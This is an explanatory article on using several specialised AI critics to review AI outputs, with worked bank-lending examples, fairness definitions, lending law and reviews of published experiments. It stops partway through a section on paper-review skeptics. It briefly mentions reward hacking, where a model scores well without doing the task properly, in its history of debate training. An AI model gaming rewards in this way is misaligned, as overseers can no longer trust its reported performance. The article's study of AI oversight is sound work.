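# Reviewing AI outputs with several specialised critics: risk, compliance and fairness

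## How a single critic reviews an AI output

An AI critic is a model that reads another AI system's output and reports faults in it before anyone acts on it. Researchers have designed critics for program code, text summaries, bank lending and machine-shop instructions, usually because people cannot check AI output fast enough or well enough on their own. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced programmers paid by OpenAI took a median of about fifty minutes to review each short piece of model-written code, and still missed many bugs that a model caught.

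A single critic normally looks for every kind of fault at once. Some proposals replace it with several critics, each looking for one kind of fault, such as excessive risk, rule-breaking or unfair treatment, and reconcile their reports by a vote, a veto or a debate. Whether this is an improvement depends largely on what a single critic already does.

The *generator* is the AI system whose output is under review. The *critic* reviews that output using a *brief*, the instructions that specify which faults to look for and what standard to apply. A *finding* is any fault the critic reports, whether or not the fault is real. The *judge*, which some papers call a moderator, is a person or another model that turns the findings into a decision. A *specialised critic* has a brief that covers a single kind of fault.

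### One review, step by step

Kulpa and Wojarnik (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Finance*, describe a design for banks and other financial firms with one generator, one critic and one judge, called the Strategist, the Critic and the Moderator. To illustrate their procedure with an invented example, suppose a small company asks for an unsecured loan of €200,000 from a bank whose policy caps such loans at €150,000.

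1. The Strategist drafts two or three alternatives, for instance to lend the full sum, to lend on conditions, or to refuse. Each comes with quoted and dated evidence, the rule that applies, the main figures, a low, middle and high estimate, and a list of risks. The Strategist may use only the documents that the bank supplies.
2. The Critic goes through each alternative and files its findings under five headings: evidence and sources, policies and limits, consistency with the documents, uncertainty, and risks or side effects. It grades each finding high, medium or low and proposes the smallest change that would cure the fault. Lending the full sum breaks the cap, so that goes under policies and limits, high severity, with the fix of cutting the loan to €150,000. A turnover figure with no date might earn a medium.
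3. The Strategist corrects the high and medium findings.
4. The Moderator throws out anything with a high-severity finding that the Strategist has not addressed, checks the arithmetic (the low estimate must not exceed the middle one, for example), and writes a recommendation with a log of who did what.

The Critic's prompt gives it three jobs by describing it as a critic "of compliance, risk, and correctness". Its five headings also call for different kinds of work, from the clerical task of spotting a missing date to judging whether a list of risks leaves out the one that matters. No heading covers unfair treatment. The Critic would have difficulty detecting it even if one did, because it is allowed to rely only on the documents it is given, and unfairness often shows only when one applicant is compared with another.

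The outcome also depends heavily on the severity grade. If the Critic grades a real breach as medium and the Strategist fails to fix it, the Moderator's instructions do not require it to reject the result. The Critic does not see the corrected version in this four-step sequence, so the Moderator alone decides whether a correction is good enough.

Kulpa and Wojarnik describe their paper as conceptual, and it contains no experiment. They expect the three roles to catch more errors than a single agent would, and they list this as a hypothesis for others to test. Their main reason is that existing software frameworks can make models work together in such roles, but this shows little more than that such a system can be built. Even a successful test would compare one critic with none, so it would leave open whether three critics are better than one.

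A critic for a machine shop has more power than this one and less discretion. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, built a system that advises engineers on cutting titanium rotor blades, where a wrong correction to the tool's position can mean a scrapped part. Here the critic itself makes the first decision: accept, revise or escalate to a human. To accept, it must find that the answer passes four classes of explicit check:

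- The answer addresses what the user asked.
- Every number traces back to the output of a calculation tool.
- Every constraint taken from the system's store of machining knowledge cites the entry it came from.
- The proposed adjustment is physically plausible and within set limits.

The critic may also compute an overall quality score, but an answer that fails a check does not pass, however high its score. The number of revision rounds is limited. If no answer has passed by the last round, the critic must escalate to the engineer, sending the candidate recommendation, the list of failed checks and a note of what information is missing.

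Unlike the finance design, this one has been tested. Hoang and colleagues ran 75 questions on each of six models, once with the critic and once without, after removing about 30% of the hints about which calculation tools each question needed. They scored tool choice by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the system omits a tool it needs or calls one it does not. Mean F1 rose from 0.29 without the critic to 0.67 with it. The gain is large, but the test was narrow. The experimenters planted the faults, which were missing tools, and choosing a tool is very different from judging whether a loan is too risky. The runs without a critic also had no repair stage, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

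### Where critics came from

The modern line of work starts with *AI safety via debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents through debate. Both agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human picks as winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. They argued that a person may miss a flaw in an answer but recognise it once an opponent points it out, and that the agents need to take turns because the criticism may itself be flawed. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as a question for experiment. Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits, not language. Debate has since become an actual training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies it to models that learn from AI feedback, where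 reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly, but leaves tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically to future work. Debate has had mixed results as a way of informing a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that it helped human judges but mostly did not help weaker AI ones.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used a model to critique outputs without an opponent. In one example, a model summarises a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, then changes this to a kingdom in Minecraft after a critique that the setting is a video game. People looking for flaws in such summaries found about 50% more when they had the model's critiques. In 2024, OpenAI applied the method to program code with CriticGPT, which McAleese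 and colleagues trained partly on bugs that human contractors had inserted into working answers. It caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) judged CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment and described its successor at OpenAI, a reviewer that can search the whole code base and run the code. By October 2025, that reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

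### Measuring a critic

Suppose a critic reads 100 loan recommendations, of which 20 contain one fault each and 80 are sound. It flags 16 of the faulty ones, each for the right reason, and 8 of the sound ones.

- Its *detection rate*, the share of real faults that it reports, is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%.
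- Its *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that really are faulty, is 16 out of 24, or 67%.

Precision depends on how common faults are, but the other two figures don't have to. If the same critic reviews 1,000 recommendations of which only 20 are faulty, it still reports 16 real faults but now flags 98 sound outputs as well. Precision drops to 14%, or about six false findings for every true one.

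A critic can usually buy detection with false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims a critique made, and so did the number of imaginary bugs and petty complaints. How far to go depends on what each mistake costs. Trębacz and colleagues put the value of showing someone a finding as

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ the saving from catching a real fault, $V$ the cost of having a person check the finding, and $F$ the damage that a false alarm does. With invented values of 10 for a fault caught, 1 for checking and 2 for a false alarm, a finding from the first batch of loans is worth about 5. A finding from the second is worth about −1.3, so the bank would do better not to show it to anyone. The critic is the same in both cases.

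OpenAI let its deployed code reviewer miss more problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms, on the view that programmers ignore a noisy tool. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses while training models, where an oversensitive check is tolerable. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. This figure is a rough guide to usefulness but doesn't measure precision, because people ignore correct comments and sometimes act on wrong ones.

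### Three kinds of panel

There is more than one way to add critics, and the literature tends to run them together under the heading of multi-agent evaluation.

In a *redundant panel*, all the critics answer the same question about an output. For example, the bank could run the Critic's prompt on three different models and compare the reports. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, describes the simplest version, in which several models or several runs of one model score a text. The system then averages the scores, so that one model's quirks partly cancel another's.

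In a *divided panel*, each critic answers a different question. One checks whether the loan is too risky, another whether it breaks a rule, and another whether the bank would treat a similar applicant the same way. *RADAR* (2025), a system for judging whether a model's responses are safe, has one role that checks responses against written safety policies, another that looks for hidden risks, a third that makes counterarguments, and an arbiter that makes the final decision. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, describes the general method as sending the same output to several critics with different briefs, collecting their independent reviews, and revising. The survey says this detects errors more comprehensively than a model correcting itself, but self-correction is a weaker baseline than a separate critic with a broad brief.

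An *opposed pair* is two models, one told to argue for an output and the other to argue against it. Neither is asked for a balanced opinion. This courtroom arrangement descends from the 2018 debate proposal. In CourtEval, one of the systems Yu covers, a grader scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender argues for the text, and the grader then revises the score.

The difference matters most when critics disagree. If two members of a redundant panel give opposite answers, at least one is wrong, but both critics may be right when the risk critic objects to a loan and the compliance critic does not. An opposed pair is designed to disagree, so its disagreement alone is not evidence about the loan.

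Published panels are not always clearly redundant or divided. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts panels into "collective consensus" and "task decomposition", which is roughly the same distinction. It places ChatEval under consensus, but ChatEval's members have different personas, which may attend to different qualities of a text while all discussing the same overall rating. Yu reports that ChatEval's advantage shrinks when every member has the same persona. This gives some support for giving critics different briefs, but the result comes from grading open-ended answers, and ChatEval's members talk to each other, which critics in a divided panel need not do.

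### The argument for several specialised critics

The case for replacing one broad critic with a divided panel is rarely set out in full. It needs four premises.

1. A critic looking for one kind of fault finds more of that kind than a critic looking for everything. You and colleagues assert something like this when they write that a single AI judge suffers "cognitive overload" if it must assess every dimension in one pass.
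2. Several critics do not all miss the same faults. This is a claim about *error correlation*, how far critics make mistakes on the same items beyond what chance would give. Three briefs handed to one underlying model may produce three reports with the same blind spot.
3. The critics' findings can be combined without losing true ones or burying them in false ones. Every critic added to a panel brings its own false alarms, and a judge who trims the list to a readable length may cut the finding that mattered.
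4. The arrangement adds no failures that outweigh the gain. You and colleagues list extra computing cost, delay and the spread of unsafe behaviour from one agent to another. Even a first critic can do damage: *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examines critics inside an automated search for machine-learning models and finds that some make the search worse, especially when their errors all push the same way. Its advice, to compare any critic with a run that has none, comes from repeated search and not from the review of a single output, but it costs little to follow in either case.

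If the first premise fails and the other three hold, there is still a case for several critics, but they might as well all have the same broad brief. If the first two hold and the third fails, the panel finds more faults but the bank does not make better loans.

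## What risk, compliance and fairness critics look for

A specialised critic needs a brief precise enough that two people reading one of the critic's findings could agree on whether it is true. The brief has to specify what question the critic asks about an output, what standard it applies, what evidence it needs and what counts as a finding. Risk, compliance and fairness critics differ on all four, most of all on the evidence they need.

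### The three briefs

A *risk critic* assesses what could go wrong if someone acts on the output, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. It compares the risk with a limit, such as the largest expected loss that a bank will accept on one loan. Suppose a borrower has a 12% chance of defaulting, and a default would cost the bank $10,000. The expected loss is 0.12 × $10,000, or $1,200. If the evidence only narrows the chance of default to between 6% and 18%, the expected loss is between $600 and $1,800, and a bank with a limit of $1,000 can't tell whether the loan exceeds it. The critic therefore needs the probabilities, the size of the losses and the uncertainty in both. A finding must be specific enough to check, so "This loan looks risky" doesn't qualify. It identifies a possible loss that the output leaves out, an estimate that the evidence doesn't support, or more confidence than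 the evidence allows.

A *compliance critic* checks whether the output breaks any rule that applies to it, using the rule's wording on the day of the decision. To tell whether a rule applies, the critic also needs facts such as where the applicant lives, whether the borrower is a person or a company, and whether the loan is secured by a home. In each finding, the critic names the rule, shows why it covers the case, and identifies the passage that breaks it or the required passage that is missing.

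A *fairness critic* checks whether the system treats people or groups differently without a good reason. Its standard is a definition of equal treatment, with a threshold for how large a difference matters, and its evidence is a comparison between cases or groups. A finding gives the two cases or groups, the size of the difference, and the definition under which it is unfair.

### A loan refusal with three faults

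Suppose the borrower in the example above is a man who asked a US bank for a $15,000 personal loan, and an AI drafts the bank's refusal. The draft, an internal note and a letter to the applicant, has three faults.

- The note gives the expected loss as $1,200, which is over the bank's limit, and leaves out the range.
- The letter gives no reasons for the refusal and does not tell the applicant that he can ask for them.
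- The applicant's postcode was one of the main factors that lowered his score. In his city, the postcodes that score worst are those where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, so the postcode stands in for ethnicity.

The risk critic should catch the missing range, because it can compare the note with the scoring model's output. The natural repair is to state the range and ask for a document that would narrow it, or to pass the case to a person. The critic would probably miss the other two faults. A letter without reasons does not change the chance of default, and if the postcode predicts default, a risk critic has reason to approve of using it.

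The compliance critic should catch the missing reasons, but only if it has the whole rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the federal ban on discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rules on refusals, gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. It also requires any reasons the lender discloses to be specific and to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. But the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, lets the lender leave the reasons out if it tells the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days. A critic told to flag every refusal without reasons would raise false alarms on lawful letters. The letter in the example neither gives reasons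 nor mentions the right to request them, so this finding is correct.

A lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, so the corrected letter has to mention the postcode. It does not have to explain how or why the postcode counted against the applicant. Once it lists the postcode, the letter complies with the notice requirements, even though the lender still uses the postcode to decide who gets a loan. The CFPB's circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms was withdrawn in May 2025, according to the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duties remain in the regulation.

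Whether using the postcode is itself unlawful depends on the date. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised *disparate impact*, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful, whatever the lender intended, if it harms a protected group more than others without a legitimate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this principle. A neutral factor now breaches the regulation only if it works as a proxy that someone intentionally designed or applied to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes it. Nothing in the applicant's file suggests that anyone chose postcodes to exclude a minority, so a compliance critic that applies the current text should not report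 a breach. A model that relied on the decades of older legal writing in its training data might well report one.

The law could change again. Two organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 to challenge the CFPB's change, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Theirs was the second suit over the new rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB's main argument is that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, has no wording about the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents point to the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at effects. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces federal discrimination law, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like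 CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. However, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, so the same postcode could still be a compliance finding if the applicant had wanted a mortgage.

The fairness critic checks the remaining issue, the postcode. It considers the missing range and reasons only if they affect some groups more than others.

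### Why one refusal seldom reveals unfairness

The fairness critic needs to compare decisions, using either the same case with one attribute changed or a batch of cases. From a single loan refusal, it can flag that the applicant's postcode may have led to the refusal, but it can't show that a similar applicant from another part of the city would have got the loan.

To test whether an attribute affected a decision, the critic has to be able to change it and run the generator again. For example, it could resubmit a refused application with a postcode from a higher-scoring district. If the generator then approves it, the postcode decided the case. The file doesn't record the applicant's ethnicity, so the critic can't test that directly and would need census figures to connect it with the postcode.

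Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *MASCA*, ran this kind of test on a credit system of specialised agents. Three agents prepare the applicant's data. A risk team of three then examines credit history, income and debt, while another agent makes the case for lending. A further layer weighs risk against reward and decides. The agents share the work of making a decision rather than reviewing a finished one, and none is assigned to check compliance or fairness. The researchers looked for bias themselves, from outside the system.

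In one test, researchers took 115 loan applications from men and changed only the gender, to female. The decision changed in 14 cases. Accuracy fell from 65.22% to 58.26%, or from 75 correct decisions to 67, so 11 of the changed decisions must have gone from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Nobody could have found this by reading one application. The count of 14 does not show how many decisions changed from approval to refusal and how many from refusal to approval. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the test needs a second run of the unchanged applications to show how many decisions would have changed anyway.

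When the researchers removed gender altogether, accuracy fell further, to 51.30%. They take this as a sign of indirect bias through features that correlate with gender. The drop is weak evidence of this, because removing any information a system uses can lower its accuracy.

A more basic problem is that their test of ethnicity applies the four-fifths rule to accuracy instead of approval rates. Under this rule of thumb from US employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. They report 87.5% for Asian applicants, but they got this by dividing 52.5%, which they also give as the system's accuracy for that group, by its overall accuracy of 60%. Their other scores do allow the right calculation for Black applicants. If both runs used the same 200 applications, as the arithmetic suggests, the system approved 153 when they were labelled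 as coming from Black applicants and 168 in the original run, a ratio of 91%.

The same scores give reason to doubt how much the specialised agents helped. On 200 German credit records, the best version of MASCA was right 60% of the time, against 42.5% for a single GPT-4o agent doing all the tasks. The scores imply that 132 of the 200 applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time. MASCA approved 110 of the 132 good risks (83%) and 58 of the 68 bad ones (85%), so it didn't tell them apart. The single agent's scores add up only if the paper has swapped two of them. If so, the agent approved 59 people and was no better at telling good risks from bad. MASCA's advantage on this dataset would then come from approving more people in a sample made up mostly of good risks.

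A fairness critic can check a batch of ordinary decisions without running anything again, but the batch has to be large. Suppose the bank approves 76 of 100 applicants from one group and 66 of 100 from another. If the bank treated both groups identically, chance would still produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in eight. With 400 applicants in each group, that would happen less than one time in 500. A real gap may also have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in income, so the critic has to compare applicants whose finances are similar.

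### What the critic may know about applicants

A batch is only useful if the critic knows who belongs to which group, and US law often prevents this. Regulation B bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances (CFPB, 2017). Lenders also may not consider these characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law allows it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), and the 2026 rule did not amend this provision. The largest exception is for mortgages. Lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*. Regulation B also allows lenders to collect information that they use only to test their own compliance.

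For the personal loan in the example, the bank normally has no record of the applicant's ethnicity. The fairness critic has to estimate it, typically from names and addresses, or settle for swapping postcodes. The ban stops the bank from using ethnicity directly, but also makes it harder to check whether the postcode is acting as a proxy for it.

The EU's AI Act deals with this problem more directly, by putting stricter duties on uses that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm William Fry, AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is in this class whatever else the system does. The duties for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The category covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the company loan in the earlier example would fall outside it.

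In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added an article that allows both developers of AI systems and organisations that use them, such as banks, to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Under EU law, sensitive data includes ethnic origin. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must control access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Keeping data from other parties matters for AI critics because many of them run on another company's servers. A bank would have to establish that sending such records to an outside model was lawful before doing so. The article permits banks that use someone else's credit system to look for bias in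 this way but does not require them to.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

Even with perfect data, a fairness critic can't report anything until someone has told it what equal treatment means. Three definitions are common.

- *Demographic parity* means that the bank approves the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates* means that, among people who would repay, the bank refuses the same share of each group, and among people who would default, it approves the same share of each group.
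- *Calibration* means that a score has the same meaning in every group. Of the applicants whom the system gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% do default, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group.

These definitions conflict when groups have different *base rates*, which here means the share of applicants who would repay. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 50 of 100 in group B. The table compares two lending policies.

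| Policy | Group | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Approval rate | Share of approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 95% |
| Equal error rates | B | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 55% | 82% |
| Equal repayment | A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 90% |
| Equal repayment | B | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90% |

With equal error rates, the bank refuses 10% of those who would repay and approves 20% of those who would default, in both groups. But approved applicants are then more likely to repay in group A than in group B. The other policy removes that difference, but under it someone who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A (40%) as in group B (10%). Neither policy gives demographic parity. If the bank approved 65 people from each group to achieve it, it would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would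 repay and lend to 15 in group B who would default, even if it could predict perfectly who would repay.

A different scoring model would not get around this. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived the relation between these quantities while studying tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Rewritten for loans, it is

$$d = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot g$$

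where $b$ is the base rate, $v$ the share of approved applicants who repay, $g$ the share of good payers whom the bank approves, and $d$ the share of defaulters whom it approves. Under the equal-repayment policy, $v$ and $g$ are both 0.9 in each group. For group A, $d$ is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 0.4. For group B it is 1 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 0.1. If $v$ and $g$ are the same in both groups and $b$ is not, $d$ has to differ, unless every approved applicant repays or the bank approves no good payers at all.

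Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required that scores be calibrated, that people who would repay have the same average score in each group, and that the same hold for people who would default. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

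Demographic parity appeals to people who think the base rates result from past discrimination, for example because group B has had to borrow on worse terms. Equal error rates protect people who would repay from facing a higher chance of refusal because of their group. Calibration lets a loan officer interpret a score without knowing the applicant's group. Choosing among these definitions is partly a moral decision, and a bank that only tells its critic to "check for unfairness" leaves that decision to the model.

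The available evidence also limits which definition of fairness a critic can apply. A critic can check demographic parity from decisions and group membership alone, and repayment among approved applicants once enough loans have ended. Equal error rates are harder to check, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A workable brief might read: "Report a finding if approval rates for applicants with similar income and debt differ by more than five points between groups, in a batch of at least 2,000 decisions." Another bank could reasonably use a different definition, and its critic could reach the opposite conclusion about the same loans.

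### Faults under two briefs, and under none

The refusal letter shows that the critics' briefs overlap. The postcode is a fairness fault because of whom it excludes and a compliance fault because the letter doesn't disclose it. The missing reasons are a compliance fault, but a risk critic that counts fines and lawsuits as losses should report them too. If the bank's own policy requires a range with every estimate, the overconfident note is also a compliance fault.

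Overlap between critics is mostly harmless, since it gives a second chance to catch a fault. A judge who counts findings can still mistake two reports of one fault for two faults, but can avoid this by grouping findings by the passage they concern. Overlap causes more trouble when the critics recommend different repairs for the same fault. The fairness critic may recommend removing the postcode from the score, while the risk critic recommends keeping it because it predicts default. The judge then needs a rule for choosing between them.

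Gaps between the critics' briefs are worse, because all three critics can miss the same error. Suppose the AI misread the applicant's payslip and recorded an income of $24,000 instead of $42,000. The risk critic works from the recorded income and finds the risk estimate reasonable. The compliance critic sees "insufficient income" among the reasons, which accurately describes a factor the bank considered. The fairness critic compares the applicant with other people on $24,000 and finds that the bank refused them as well. All three critics follow their briefs correctly and still pass a refusal based on a misread payslip.

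The single Critic that Kulpa and Wojarnik designed for banks would be more likely to catch factual errors, because its headings include evidence and consistency with the documents. A bank that replaced it with these three specialists would gain a check on fairness but lose its check on facts. The bank could add a fourth critic to compare every figure with its source, but that critic would miss a letter that is insulting or answers the wrong application. Specialists only cover the faults that someone thought of beforehand, which is a reason to keep a critic with a broad brief as well.

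## Whether dividing the review finds more faults

The case for a divided panel depends on critics detecting faults better when their briefs are narrow. If they don't, dividing the review finds fewer faults.

In a strictly divided panel, each critic reports only the faults that its own brief covers, so only one critic can catch any given fault. The panel's detection rate is

$$D = \sum_k s_k d_k$$

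where $s_k$ is the share of all faults that belong to kind $k$, and $d_k$ is the detection rate of the critic responsible for that kind. Faults outside every brief count as one more kind, with a detection rate of zero.

Suppose 40% of the faults in a bank's loan recommendations concern risk, 40% compliance and 10% fairness. The other 10% are misread payslips and similar errors that none of the three specialists is asked to check. A general critic finds 60% of every kind. If the specialists also find 60% in their own areas, the panel finds 54% of all faults, because it does no better in those areas and misses the remaining errors. The specialists would have to find about 67% in their areas to match the general critic. The benefit of improving a specialist also depends on how common its kind of fault is. Raising the compliance critic's rate by ten points adds four points to the total, while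 the fairness critic would have to go from 60% to 100% to add as much.

The formula treats all faults as equally bad. A bank that considers an unlawful refusal worse than an overstated risk can instead let $s_k$ be the share of total harm caused by faults of kind $k$.

### Three specialists against three general passes

Three specialists together read the output three times, so comparing them with one general pass counts any faults that two extra readings would have found anyway as a benefit of dividing the review. The fair comparison is with a redundant panel, in which a general critic reviews the output three times for the same money and pools its findings.

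How many faults one critic finds over repeated passes depends on whether the passes miss the same faults. A critic that finds 60% of faults in one pass would find 94% in three if the passes missed faults independently, but still 60% if every pass missed the same ones. Most, but not all, of the misses might also overlap. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each pass has a 90% chance of finding any easy fault and a 30% chance of finding any hard one. One pass would still find 60% overall, and three would find 83%.

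| Arrangement | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| One general pass | 60% |
| Three specialists, each finding 60% of its own kind | 54% |
| Three specialists, each finding 80% of its own kind | 72% |
| Three general passes, half the faults easy and half hard | 83% |

To reach 83%, the specialists would have to find 92% of the faults in their own areas.

Combining the flags from several reviews also combines their false alarms, and specialists may raise fewer of these. If three general reviews each wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs, together they could flag as many as 30%. Three specialists that each wrongly flag 4% would together flag at most 12%. A fair test therefore compares the two approaches at the same cost and reports both the share of faults found and the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged.

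Specialists can have advantages besides narrow attention. Their narrower instructions leave room for the full text of a rule, and the system can require them to do checks that a general critic might skip, such as opening a cited document. Most experiments do not test these advantages separately.

### One criterion at a time

The cleanest test of narrow attention changes only how many questions a model answers at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran this test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using three fast, low-priced models. The models graded chemistry answers, chatbot replies, learners' essays and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared their 5,003 verdicts with those of human raters. Each request contained a single criterion in one set of runs and the whole rubric, with identical wording, in the other, where the model returned a verdict on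 every criterion.

Some researchers recommend separate requests because an impression of one quality can influence the grade for another, a *halo effect* that psychologists first documented in human raters. In this test, using separate requests made little difference. It changed none of the study's main conclusions, and the judges fell more than 15 points short of the human raters on 12 of 31 graded criteria either way. The study mainly compared these models with a cheaper type of classifier, and the two sets of runs took place eight days apart. Separate requests may still have helped or hurt on particular criteria.

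The result counts against the idea that a current model suffers "cognitive overload" when it answers roughly five questions in one pass. It is weaker evidence about critics, because the judges were given the criteria and had to return a verdict on each. A critic of a loan recommendation has to find faults that nobody has pointed out, and may stop after finding a few.

Sending one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much. One reason is that providers often charge less for text that a request shares with recent ones. A general critic that runs three times can get the same discount on the text it reads, but it writes three full reviews. Giving the general critic as many calls as the specialists can therefore give it a larger budget than they have.

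### Varied verifiers or the best one repeated

Early work with several critics did not separate the effect of having more critics from the effect of having different ones. *N-Critics* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) used comments from a group of critics, along with the model's own feedback, to refine the model's output. It reported less toxic text and fewer factual errors. This suggests that criticism followed by revision helps, but one critic asked several times might have done as well.

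Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) made that comparison in *Multi-Agent Verification*. They wrote 20 "aspect verifiers", each of which checks one aspect of an answer, such as its mathematics, logic or facts, and returns True or False. The verifiers ran on two small, now outdated models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Some verifiers approved or rejected an answer directly, while others worked through it step by step or tried extreme cases.

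1. A generator writes 16 candidate answers to a question.
2. Each verifier approves or rejects each candidate.
3. The system adds up the approvals and returns the candidate with the most.

For each subject, the researchers used separate validation questions to choose the subset of the 20 verifiers that worked best. They then compared that subset with its single best verifier, queried as many times as the subset had members. They did this on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column comes from a separate comparison that used all 20 verifiers.

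| Test and generator | Chosen subset | Best verifier repeated | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.7 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 64.7 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GPQA, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| GPQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 55 | 49 |
| GPQA, GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 42 | 49 |
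| GPQA, GPT-4o | 59 | 58 | 55 |

The chosen subset beats the repeated verifier in seven of the eight rows, which suggests that variety helps, but the gaps are too small to establish it. The MMLU-Pro results come from 300 questions, and the four gaps amount to one, four, seven and two questions. GPQA has 100 questions, so each percentage point is one question, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both arrangements answered the same questions, but how much more depends on how often they disagreed. If the eight-question gap for GPT-4o-mini came from 20 disagreements, 14 one way and six the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The eight rows are also not independent tests, because all four generators answered the same questions.

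The last column weakens the case further. Summed over the four generators, all 20 verifiers together got 830 of 1,200 MMLU-Pro answers right, while one verifier repeated got 831. On GPQA, each approach got 194 of 400 right. The full set also used more queries. So any advantage from variety came from choosing verifiers that suited the questions.

An unsuitable verifier can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a verifier told to check unit conversions receives a wrong answer to a problem that has no units, finds no conversion errors, and approves it. A system that adds up approvals would count this one as support for the answer, even though the verifier had nothing to check.

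Even if the chosen subset had clearly won, this would not have shown that specialised briefs alone were the reason, because its members also varied in method and could run on different models. The verifiers also had a different task from finding faults. They had to help pick the best of 16 answers, which is possible without identifying any faults, and the experiment gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

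### Five skeptics reading research papers

Published reviews of research papers list faults that a critic's findings can be compared with. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) uses such reviews to test five "skeptics", which look for weaknesses that a paper's authors have not acknowledged. The skeptics cover methodology, theory, reproducibility, fairness and the scope of the claims.

Each skeptic raises a concern and backs it with a quotation from the paper. A model playing the paper's authors replies, and the skeptic either sharpens the concern or withdraws it. A moderator then rules on the concern and may ask for up to two more specific ones. Finally, in a step called Panel Review, one model call re-examines each surviving concern from all five points of view.

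The researchers tested the system on 100 papers with 575 reference weaknesses, taken from peer reviews and criticisms in later papers. *Coverage* is the share of these weaknesses that the system's top ten concerns match. Their "precision" is the share of the system's concerns that match a reference weakness. It understates the true precision because no list of a paper's weaknesses is complete. When the researchers examined 100 unmatched concerns themselves, they judged only 13 to be factually wrong.

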